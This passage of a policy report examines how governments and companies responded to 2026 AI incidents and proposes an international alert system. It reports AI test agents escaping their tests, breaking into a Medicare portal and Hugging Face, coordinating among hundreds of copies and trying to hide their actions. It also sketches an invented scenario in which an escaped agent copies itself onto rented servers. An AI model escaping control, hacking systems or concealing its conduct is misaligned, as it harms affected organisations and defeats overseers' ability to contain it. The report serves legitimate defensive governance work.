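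Ministers' staff also worried about publicity. On 18 September one of them noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and asked whether it would publish this one too. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so there was less reason to keep the flaw quiet until it was fixed. A treaty requiring governments to report AI incidents to each other would meet the same reluctance.

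### The attack on Hugging Face

The second break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

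After the attack ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it with its own test. If its agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, that week would have been dangerous. The US government could have used a hotline to deny ordering an attack, but it could not have explained what had happened, because OpenAI didn't know yet.

Other laboratories had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, and Meta revealed that its models had hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

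### Who acted at each step

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI, weeks later | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI identified the agents |
| Notify | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | Hugging Face told the public |
| Assess | Services Australia and Australia's signals intelligence agency, with OpenAI's help | The two companies, then METR and other outside researchers, then the UN Panel |
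| Decide | Services Australia | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Act | Services Australia closed the portal | OpenAI contained its agents |

Companies handled most of the response in both cases, and a national government made the main decisions in one. The UN's scientific panel is the only international body in the table. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the panel concluded that the Hugging Face incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. That conclusion is fair, although we can't infer from one incident how often controls fail. The panel reached it only after OpenAI and METR had published their own reports.

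Both break-ins had ended before any outsider could have warned governments. The Medicare agent had finished its work weeks before OpenAI noticed, and the attack on Hugging Face ended three days before the public heard of it. Even an international body with full powers and staff on call all night could not have stopped either one unless it had its own way of monitoring OpenAI's tests.

A fast warning system might have helped between the two incidents. The Medicare agent got in 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had spotted this immediately and told governments and other companies, they would have had three weeks to ask whether OpenAI's other agents could escape their tests. We can't know whether anyone would have used the time well. But OpenAI would have needed better internal monitoring to detect the first incident before diplomacy could help.

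### Three responses in one week

Governments responded together in four main ways. The table counts the days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Response | Date | Days | Who took part | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 67 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Requests to companies and other governments |
| UN Security Council meeting | 23 September | 69 | Council members, three company chiefs and one scientist | A debate |
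| US-China incident channel | 25 September | 71 | United States and China | An agreement to set one up |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | 116 | Nine governments and nine companies | Voluntary promises |

The Finnish president's office put the call online on 21 September, as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), so the lag was 67 days. Some reports date the call to 22 September and credit it to 21 countries. The Dutch government published it that day with one country added to the list, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

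These may not have been responses to the Hugging Face incident alone. The call cites AI systems breaking into real computer networks, but also warnings from scientists and company executives. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched it with Finnish President Alexander Stubb, said that concerns voiced by people at AI companies had prompted it, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). One such warning came on 8 September from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. The call came 13 days later.

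The calendar also affected how soon governments met. World leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, and France, which wanted international rules on AI, held the Security Council's rotating presidency that month. In mid-September, Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* reported the plan for a Council meeting and a plea from the UN's human rights chief for urgent action on AI. Xi was also due in Washington for a summit that covered trade and security. If Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 1 September and the meetings had kept their dates, the lag to the Council meeting would have been 22 days instead of 69, without any government working faster.

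The call's signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call isn't binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call doesn't specify the capability thresholds.

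Albanese signed the call for governments to share incident reports. His office had learned of the Medicare break-in two days before the call appeared, and he told the public three days after it appeared. He was therefore probably holding back a report of his own while asking other governments to share theirs. The delay was short and the investigation was still under way, but the case suggests that a duty to share reports needs a deadline.

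Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, thought the call was a distraction. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the US could already hold companies to account under European rules and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that enforcing a law is faster than negotiating a treaty, but the Australian case makes me less confident that hacking laws would be enough. A government taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law there, though officials' early view was that it probably hadn't, according to The Insider. The government now plans AI safety legislation, which it hopes to pass in 2027.

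### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council is in principle the UN body best equipped for an emergency, because it can meet at short notice and adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But its meeting on 23 September served more to inform members than to decide on action. The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

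Bengio, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all called for AI incidents to be reported. Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, as well as secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about threats. Amodei called for international reporting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman's request is weakened by OpenAI's own delay of at least 29 days in telling Australia about an incident it had already recorded.

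Governments were further apart. China's ambassador supported emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios warned against global governance and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy envoy said each state should decide its own controls on AI, and any dialogue should proceed by consensus among governments. The United States and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so a binding decision on AI would have to satisfy both.

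Gabriela Ramos, the former OECD official who argues that governments can move fast, complained in IPS Journal that the Council had heard almost entirely from industry and that its security mandate kept it from discussing many of AI's other harms. She also noted that many members did not want the Council to encroach on other UN agencies' work. I think the narrow mandate is an advantage in an emergency. The wish to leave AI to other agencies is more worrying, because none of them is responsible for responding to an AI incident either.

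### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November, heads of state and government from nine countries and the chiefs of nine companies signed a joint text on AI safety and security. France published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

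The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Australia and Germany had supported the September call but are not on the Paris list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which were all involved in the summer's incidents, did sign, whereas most intergovernmental texts bind nobody who would hold the information about such incidents.

The signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They call rapid alert systems essential, but they don't say who will build one, who will run it or when it will start. They "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, which is weaker than promising to do either. They also see value in exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help and what it might cover, but they don't commit to creating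 one.

The text does better at specifying what deserves a warning. It covers serious cyber incidents, loss of control over an AI system, and other early signs of serious harm. A scheme built on this wording could catch events that most existing laws miss because no harm has yet occurred. It would also cover reports between companies, from companies to governments, and between governments.

Some promises are firmer. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is relevant to the summer's two incidents, which both involved internal agents rather than products on sale. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format. The promise to support outside testing is looser, since it applies only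 where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The Paris text sets no deadlines or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. For warnings, the missing deadline seems to me more serious than the missing penalties, because a company may have its own reasons to send a warning, but without a deadline it can decide for itself what "timely" means. The health regulations give states a limit in hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days with Medicare, and the Paris text doesn't clearly rule out such a delay in future.

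The signatories also want alert systems to build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents, which should save time because those arrangements already have staff and contacts. But a cybersecurity team rated the Medicare break-in as low impact and did not think to call the AI Safety Institute. An alert system that used the same impact scale would probably have given the incident the same rating and not alerted other countries.

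### The US-China talks

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the first two meetings produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, among other things. On 20 September, shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and senior Chinese officials discussed setting up an AI incident channel. The day before, Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

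The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. Both governments promise a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November. Officials would have to settle the difference in vocabulary before they could define an incident.

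Neither statement defined one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would handle communications on each side. These cases would need different people, since a central banker might be the right contact for a market crash but not for a stolen model.

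The lack of detail was understandable in September. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives, and Hardt's findings on ambassadors suggest the same. Forming that habit requires officials to meet more often than their presidents do.

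The presidents met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other, but that it remained unclear what this would cover and how it would work. In September they had agreed to "establish" a channel. The newspaper may have been paraphrasing loosely, but if its wording is accurate, the commitment had weakened in eight weeks.

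Trump's rejection of "globalist" regulation on the same trip is consistent with his support for a channel to Beijing, since a phone line doesn't restrict companies. But the channel will be less useful if he also resists reporting rules at home, because Washington could then share only what companies choose to disclose. On the Medicare timetable, Washington's first call to Beijing would have come almost three months late.

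The United States and China also continued to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought that Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident America was ahead, but that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

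The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the understanding as covering "any military decisions" in one version and only major military actions in the other. The difference is large because a missile defence system that fires within seconds would break the broader rule but might be allowed under the narrower one.

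VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding may still be useful if it leads both armed forces to discuss which decisions they want humans to make. For now it rests on one official's recollection of a conversation. We would expect a vague promise based on Fearon's argument about verification, since neither side can inspect the other's command systems.

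As of 4 December, 70 days after the White House announcement, there is no public evidence that the incident channel is operating. Neither side has named the officials who would answer, published a definition of an incident or announced a test call. The channel could exist in secret, as some military lines do, but it would also depend on companies knowing whom to alert. It is safest to treat it as an agreement to build a channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at this month's G20 summit in Miami, which gives their officials another date to work towards.

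### Leaders met quickly, but no international body contained anything

Defenders of intergovernmental work can point out that leaders of 20 countries, the Security Council and the two main AI powers all took up the problem within 71 days of Hugging Face's disclosure, without waiting for the next AI summit. The incident channel is also a narrow agreement, the kind that governments reached fastest in other fields. Governments agreed to the channel even though Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax on 14 September, so a government's general attitude to AI safety may be a poor predictor of whether it will accept one limited duty.

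No international body detected, stopped or repaired anything, but this doesn't show that such bodies are slow. No government had given one the task, and both break-ins were over before anyone could have asked for help. We can learn more from the incidents about detection and notification, where a company took weeks and nobody had agreed in advance whom it should tell.

Some preparations for the next incident have improved. OpenAI now says it will publicly report incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Australian ministers now know which of their own offices to call. But governments would still warn each other much as they would have in June, through whatever contacts their officials happened to have.

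Governments got further in about the same time after Chernobyl. Within 111 days of the explosion, experts had agreed on the full texts of two nuclear conventions, whereas on the 116th day after Hugging Face's disclosure, nine governments saw value in exploring whether a mechanism would help. Nobody has published a draft treaty on AI warnings, and governments would have to adopt one by 16 December, the day after the Miami summit ends, to match the pace of the nuclear conventions.

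The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents of 2026 reached only a statistics portal and a software company, and the drafters in 1986 could work from guidelines written after Three Mile Island. But those guidelines existed because officials had used a less serious accident to prepare for a worse one, and governments could use the incidents of 2026 the same way.

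## What a faster response system would need, from proposals and exercises

Researchers and diplomats have proposed most of the parts that a response system would need, and several organisations have put officials through simulated AI crises, but governments have built much less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reviewed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fourteen took part in international AI work on a fairly stable basis, but only seven had similarly stable arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and running joint exercises. The true number may be higher, because the review could not count confidential arrangements.

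A working system would need a shared definition of an incident, with a severity scale, and a deadline for telling governments. It would need contact points staffed at all hours and a technical team that can examine models and logs. It would also need triggers that governments have agreed on in advance, authority to act before consultations finish, and a review afterwards.

### What counts as an incident

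Governments can't reliably warn each other until they agree on what deserves a warning. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a group that brings officials and AI companies together, argues in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that a shared vocabulary should come first. He cites as a precedent the 1985 ozone convention, which gave governments common definitions and a forum for comparing data before they agreed on binding limits.

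Many definitions of an AI incident require harm. The World Internet Conference defines one as an event that causes consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property, although it also wants countries to share near misses. Under that definition, officials could argue for days about whether agents that escaped a test but caused no damage count as an incident.

Gomez and colleagues offer a more precise alternative, with eight criteria that an assessor applies in order. The first two remove events that AI did not help to cause and events that existing rules exclude, such as military ones. Under the third, three kinds of event go straight to international coordination, even if no one has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The remaining criteria cover links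 to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm on a five-level scale, spread across borders, permanent damage, and near misses that expose a weakness elsewhere.

The Medicare break-in, which the Australian agency rated as low impact, would probably have met the third criterion. But people can disagree about what counts as "loss of control". One of the ten test cases involved an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues listed the case under loss of control, yet it received only the lower-level alert.

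A severity scale also protects officials from too many warnings. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites OECD data showing that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. If these are yearly totals, a government notified of every incident in 2024 would have received about 22 notices a day, and its staff would soon have stopped reading them carefully.

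Rating events one at a time has the opposite fault, because it can miss a serious pattern. In one test case, an image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might score two or three out of five, so the case qualified for escalation only when the assessors treated the images as one pattern. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to add together technical incidents that share a root cause.

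### Getting the warning to someone who can use it

A reporting deadline would limit how long a company can keep an incident to itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The code also does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

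If Australia had applied the five-day limit to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, since it had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest. That is 24 days before it emailed the agency. The limit would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in, and it would have applied only if somebody had classed the breach as serious. Australia would also have needed a similar rule for telling other governments, since the EU deadlines cover reports from companies to regulators.

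Five days is still too long when an AI agent has escaped control. A better rule would probably require a bare warning within hours and the details later, as the nuclear convention does. The first message could list only the systems the agent has reached, the internet addresses it is using and a contact to call.

A faster system would need someone on duty at all hours to receive warnings. Tang wants to build an AI hotline on two existing networks of computer-security teams, FIRST (global) and APCERT (Asia-Pacific). Governments could extend these networks' mandates, place AI specialists inside them or connect separate AI liaison officers to them. Any of these options would be quicker than recruiting new teams in every country. Placing specialists inside the teams seems the safest, since Australia's security staff did not think to call the AI Safety Institute about Medicare. A staffed contact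 point would also have noticed OpenAI's email sooner.

A staffed hotline can still go unanswered. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Operators on the Washington-Moscow link have long exchanged hourly test messages to detect a broken line or an absent officer, but such tests can't make a minister answer. A line between technical staff might be more dependable, because an engineer can pass on a list of addresses without conceding anything about who was to blame. Warnings should go out in writing as well as by phone, so that the other side can use them without agreeing to talk.

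### Finding out what the system did

Governments that receive a warning about an AI incident will want to check it, which means examining the model and its logs (the records of what the model did). The developer usually holds both. Gomez and colleagues found that developers see most kinds of AI hazard first and have the least institutional incentive to report them. Outsiders may see the harm without knowing that AI caused it.

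Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI security institutes a formal role in crises, with funding, instead of limiting them to advising and monitoring. The institutes would need a right to see a company's logs during an emergency, because a company that shares them voluntarily might stop when they are most needed. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers already working inside a company, could start sooner than a team that first had to learn the company's systems.

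Without such a team, governments have to trust the company whose system failed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises in which this happened to senior European officials. They had no reliable way to assess the fictional model's risks, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Afterwards, they suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

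### Powers agreed before the emergency

In the same exercises, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. Agreeing on triggers in advance would shorten that debate. Wilkinson and colleagues call these triggers "red lines" and suggest that crossing one should activate a prepared protocol, such as a duty to report any use of AI to design biological weapons.

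The obvious danger with a trigger is false alarms. Suppose governments receive 2,000 incident reports a year, four of which are real emergencies. A trigger that catches all four but also fires on 2% of the others would produce about 40 false alarms, or ten for every real emergency. A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but might miss one of the four emergencies.

Overreacting to a warning can also do damage. In a role-play at Georgia Tech, participants representing governments and companies received a preliminary report of AI-enabled pathogens spreading in Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability in the game. One player's choice doesn't predict what the Chinese government would do, but it shows how a warning can lead to a response the sender didn't expect.

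Most of this risk comes from taking drastic action at the first alert. That alert could instead trigger steps that are easy to reverse, such as calling the other contact points, preserving logs, or suspending a single account. Officials would need a second confirmation before they shut down a widely used service. Catching one real emergency would justify ten false alarms that each keep a few people up all night, but not ten mistaken shutdowns of a hospital system.

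Someone then needs the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues want each government to define its emergency powers in advance, with set triggers and democratic oversight, and to invest in the technical means of using them, such as shutdown procedures for models, automatic cut-offs and ways to distribute fixes. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, published in the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, adds that governments must test whether they can suspend a system, revoke its access or isolate compromised infrastructure. He is right, because a shutdown order is useless if the company discovers during the emergency that its agents have moved elsewhere.

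Governments can prepare international decisions too. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance and leaving enforcement and burden-sharing for later. They cite an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. But the draft saved time only once governments wanted to agree. Their other suggestion, which needs less consent, is that the Financial Stability Board extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

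The last part is a review. Gomez and colleagues model it on international aviation rules, which require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame. Reviews would help other companies fix the same weakness before it caused harm, and would also reveal mistaken orders. An emergency suspension could lapse after three days unless officials renewed it, so lifting a bad order would not require everyone's agreement.

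### An invented incident

The following case and its times are made up. A Canadian company is testing an AI agent late on a Friday evening, when it is 5 a.m. on Saturday in Nairobi. The agent escapes the test, rents computers in Singapore and sets up copies of a freely downloadable AI model on them. The copies use stolen passwords to enter the scheduling system of a Kenyan port. All three countries belong to an alert system that has the seven parts.

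| Hours after the escape | What happens | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's monitoring software flags unexpected traffic | None yet |
| 2 | Engineers stop the test but find that copies are running elsewhere, which counts as loss of control | Definition |
| 3 | The company calls Canada's duty officer | Deadline |
| 3½ | The officer sends the copies' internet addresses to every contact point, without waiting for a minister | Trigger and contact points |
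| 4 | Singapore has the rented computers suspended for up to three days | Authority |
| 5 | Kenya's duty officer finds the addresses in the port's records, next to others that nobody had reported | Contact points |
| 6 | Canadian and Singaporean testers match the new addresses to the agent's logs and find a second group of rented computers | Technical team |
| 7 | Singapore suspends the second group, and the port changes its passwords | Authority |
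| 72 | Officials review the suspensions and publish the weakness that let the agent out | Review |

Now suppose Kenya's contact point is an office inbox. The alert arrives at 8.30 a.m. on Saturday, and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 51 hours after the escape. Everyone then works as fast as before. Kenya finds the unreported addresses an hour and a half later, the testers need another hour, and Singapore suspends the second group of computers an hour after that. By then the copies have been in the port's system for about 54 hours instead of seven.

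After four hours, Canada and Singapore had suspended every computer they knew about, so they could easily have told the public that the incident was over. They would not have known that anything was wrong, because nobody was reading the records in Kenya that contained evidence to the contrary.

A delay earlier in the process would affect more countries. If Canada's duty officer had needed a minister's approval and reached the minister only on Saturday afternoon, every contact point would have waited, even those with staff on duty. The times in a real incident would differ, and engineers might need days to trace the copies. But the weekend delay is plausible, given how long OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unnoticed.

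### What rehearsals have shown

The International Network's joint tests are the closest governments have come to rehearsing the technical team's work. In the first round, which members presented in San Francisco in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers compared their methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. In a later round, members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In July 2025 members reported on tests of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. According to the World Internet Conference, in February 2026 the network published points of consensus about automated testing.

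These rounds made results easier to compare, but they do not show how fast the testers could work in an emergency. Members chose the models and tasks in advance, then published the three rounds over about eight months. There is no public figure for how long the same institutes would need to examine an unfamiliar agent's logs without warning and outside working hours.

The tests also concentrate on what models can do, as most work in this field does. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that in cybersecurity the larger gap is in evidence of how attackers use AI, and with what effect. Collecting this evidence would require structured reporting across borders. Without such reporting, an institute might know a model's abilities in detail and still fail to recognise that the model was used in an attack.

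Crisis exercises for officials are better at exposing problems with decisions. In each of the European exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and made its weights public. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such leverage over a model that anyone could download.

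Shamir and colleagues report that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed important systems were, so officials couldn't decide what to protect first. Acting against FlowGPT's developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Participants thought international cooperation was necessary but found negotiations too slow for the crisis. That finding only weakly supports the critics of multilateralism, because the organisers decided how fast the crisis unfolded and the published summary gives no times for any decision. The sessions also seem to have taken place separately in each country, so officials could discuss contacting a foreign government but couldn't test whether it would respond.

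Other exercises have similar limits as evidence on international speed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played members of the US National Security Council's top committee and had to advise the president on how to respond, so the exercise tested how one government makes decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a time-sensitive scenario in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. Such ambiguity is useful to practise with because it is realistic. The first reports of the Hugging Face attack did not identify the attacker either.

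A few exercises have included more than one country or organisation. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two that America's cybersecurity agency held with companies, federal agencies and international participants. The agency planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents. In May 2026 UNICC (2026), the UN's computing centre, led technology staff from across the UN system through a simulated crisis that combined technical disruption with misinformation and legal pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology helped to run a multinational exercise on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock victims' files and demand payment. Ransomware crosses borders much as a hacking agent does, so the officials who handle it would be well suited to work on an AI alert system.

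These exercises probably made their participants better prepared, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long governments take to exchange and act on a warning about an AI incident. The Future Society's (2026) report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting about AI incidents, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only", a judgement that is hard to disprove without such a measurement.

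Measuring response times would not cost much. The organisers could send every contact point an unannounced test alert early on a Sunday and record how long each took to reply, to find a planted address in its own records and to reach someone with authority to act. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the system was improving. The WHO ran a comparable exercise, Polaris II, in April 2026 to test how countries pass on health information, mobilise staff and coordinate across borders.

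### Which kind of institution could run it

The seven parts could belong to several kinds of institution. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured how quickly any of these institutions responds in an AI emergency.

| Form | Speed in an incident | Authority | Reach | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed network | High if members share an alert format | Only what each member has at home | Potentially wide | High |
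| Regime complex | Depends on which institution responds | Divided among many bodies | Very wide | High, because much of it exists |
| Small task force | Low, but quick at writing standards | Pressure from other members | Small at first | Moderate |
| US-China core | High if both sides answer | Strong over each country's own companies | Two countries with most frontier developers | Moderate |
| International agency | High only if states delegate powers to it | Potentially strong | Potentially universal | Low |
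| Shared middle-power infrastructure | Little direct effect | Strong over the systems that members own | A few countries | Moderate |

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue for a distributed network of overlapping groups of governments, companies and experts. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Similarly, if one forum stalled, another could continue, and some experiments could fail without bringing down the rest.

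The comparison overlooks that data can change routes because all the computers on the internet follow the same technical rules, whereas governments have no common format for an AI warning. Informal contacts also become unmanageable as a network grows. Ten members form 45 pairs, few enough for officials to get to know each other, but 193 states form 18,528. A large network would need one shared alert system that reached everyone at once, with protection against forged warnings. Kerry and colleagues themselves note that engineers had to add security to the internet after building it.

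The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", in which many institutions with different members handle different parts of the problem and none is in charge. A small group could deal with military AI, for example, while a UN agency helps poorer countries gain access to the technology. Carnegie acknowledges that this arrangement can leave gaps because nobody coordinates the institutions, and that dissatisfied governments can turn to a rival forum. Both weaknesses are serious in an emergency, when each institution may assume that another is responding. AI governance already looks much like this, and incident response is one of the gaps.

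A small task force modeled on the Financial Action Task Force would suit the slower work. Its members could write reporting standards within a year or so and inspect each other's contact points. Insurers or cloud companies might then treat countries that fell short as riskier. This would be a good way to maintain an alert system, but inspectors who visit every few years can't stop an AI agent. The group would also need the United States, or its standards wouldn't cover most of the companies that matter.

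The US-China channel has the opposite strengths. The Korea Times puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, so the two governments have power over whoever owns or hosts about 90% of it. Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, want the two governments to talk regularly, and Miailhe suggests widening the existing talks between finance officials to include loss of control and the risk of an incident escalating. A bilateral channel is probably the best way to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it depends most heavily on one relationship, and the Kenyan port in the invented case would receive no information through it.

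An international agency could in theory act quickly across many countries. Governments could let its head declare an emergency without a vote, as the WHO's director-general can. In 2025, the World Internet Conference proposed a framework centred on the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The chair's statement from a conference held at the same time called for risk warnings, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". However, the organisation has a broad remit to promote beneficial, safe and fair AI, and it would need much more than a signed agreement to run a duty desk. American opposition to new oversight bodies makes an agency with authority over American companies very unlikely for now.

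Some middle powers might prefer to depend less on the United States and China. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, propose that a small coalition build and jointly own computing power, data, models and testing tools. Their 36-month plan starts with pilots in green energy trade, valuing nature and monitoring biological threats. Governments that ran their own models could study logs and order shutdowns without asking a foreign company. This would help them assess an incident and might provide trained staff for a technical team, but it would not give them access to an American or Chinese model that had escaped. The plan is also slow compared with the technology, since at the recent pace the length of tasks that models can handle would double nine times in 36 months.

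### Who gets a warning and who gets a veto

The faster forms tend to have fewer members, and the countries they leave out may bear much of the risk. Ohemeng-Boamah notes that most African countries use frontier models without producing any, yet they may suffer disproportionately from AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. He expects a system designed by the largest powers and companies to reproduce existing inequalities, and he wants countries without frontier developers to have a formal voice.

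This objection is strong, but meeting it need not slow the response much. New members slow a group down when each can block a decision, but adding one that only receives warnings just means adding an address to a mailing list. In the invented incident, including Kenya made the response faster, because the port's records contained addresses that nobody else had. Excluding Kenya would have been worse than sending its alerts to an inbox that nobody monitored. So requiring more governments' consent slows a response much more than sharing information with them does. A small group of governments could hold the emergency powers while every country received alerts, had a say in writing the rules beforehand and took part in the review.

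Sharing warnings with everyone carries a security risk. Officials in the European exercises disagreed about whether to keep threat intelligence among trusted partners or share it more widely, including with possible adversaries. A warning that explained exactly how an agent broke into a system would help criminals copy the attack. The sender could avoid much of this risk by giving all contact points what they need for defence, such as addresses to block, and giving the method of attack only to a smaller technical group. Some cases would remain difficult, because a description of what to repair often reveals how to break in.

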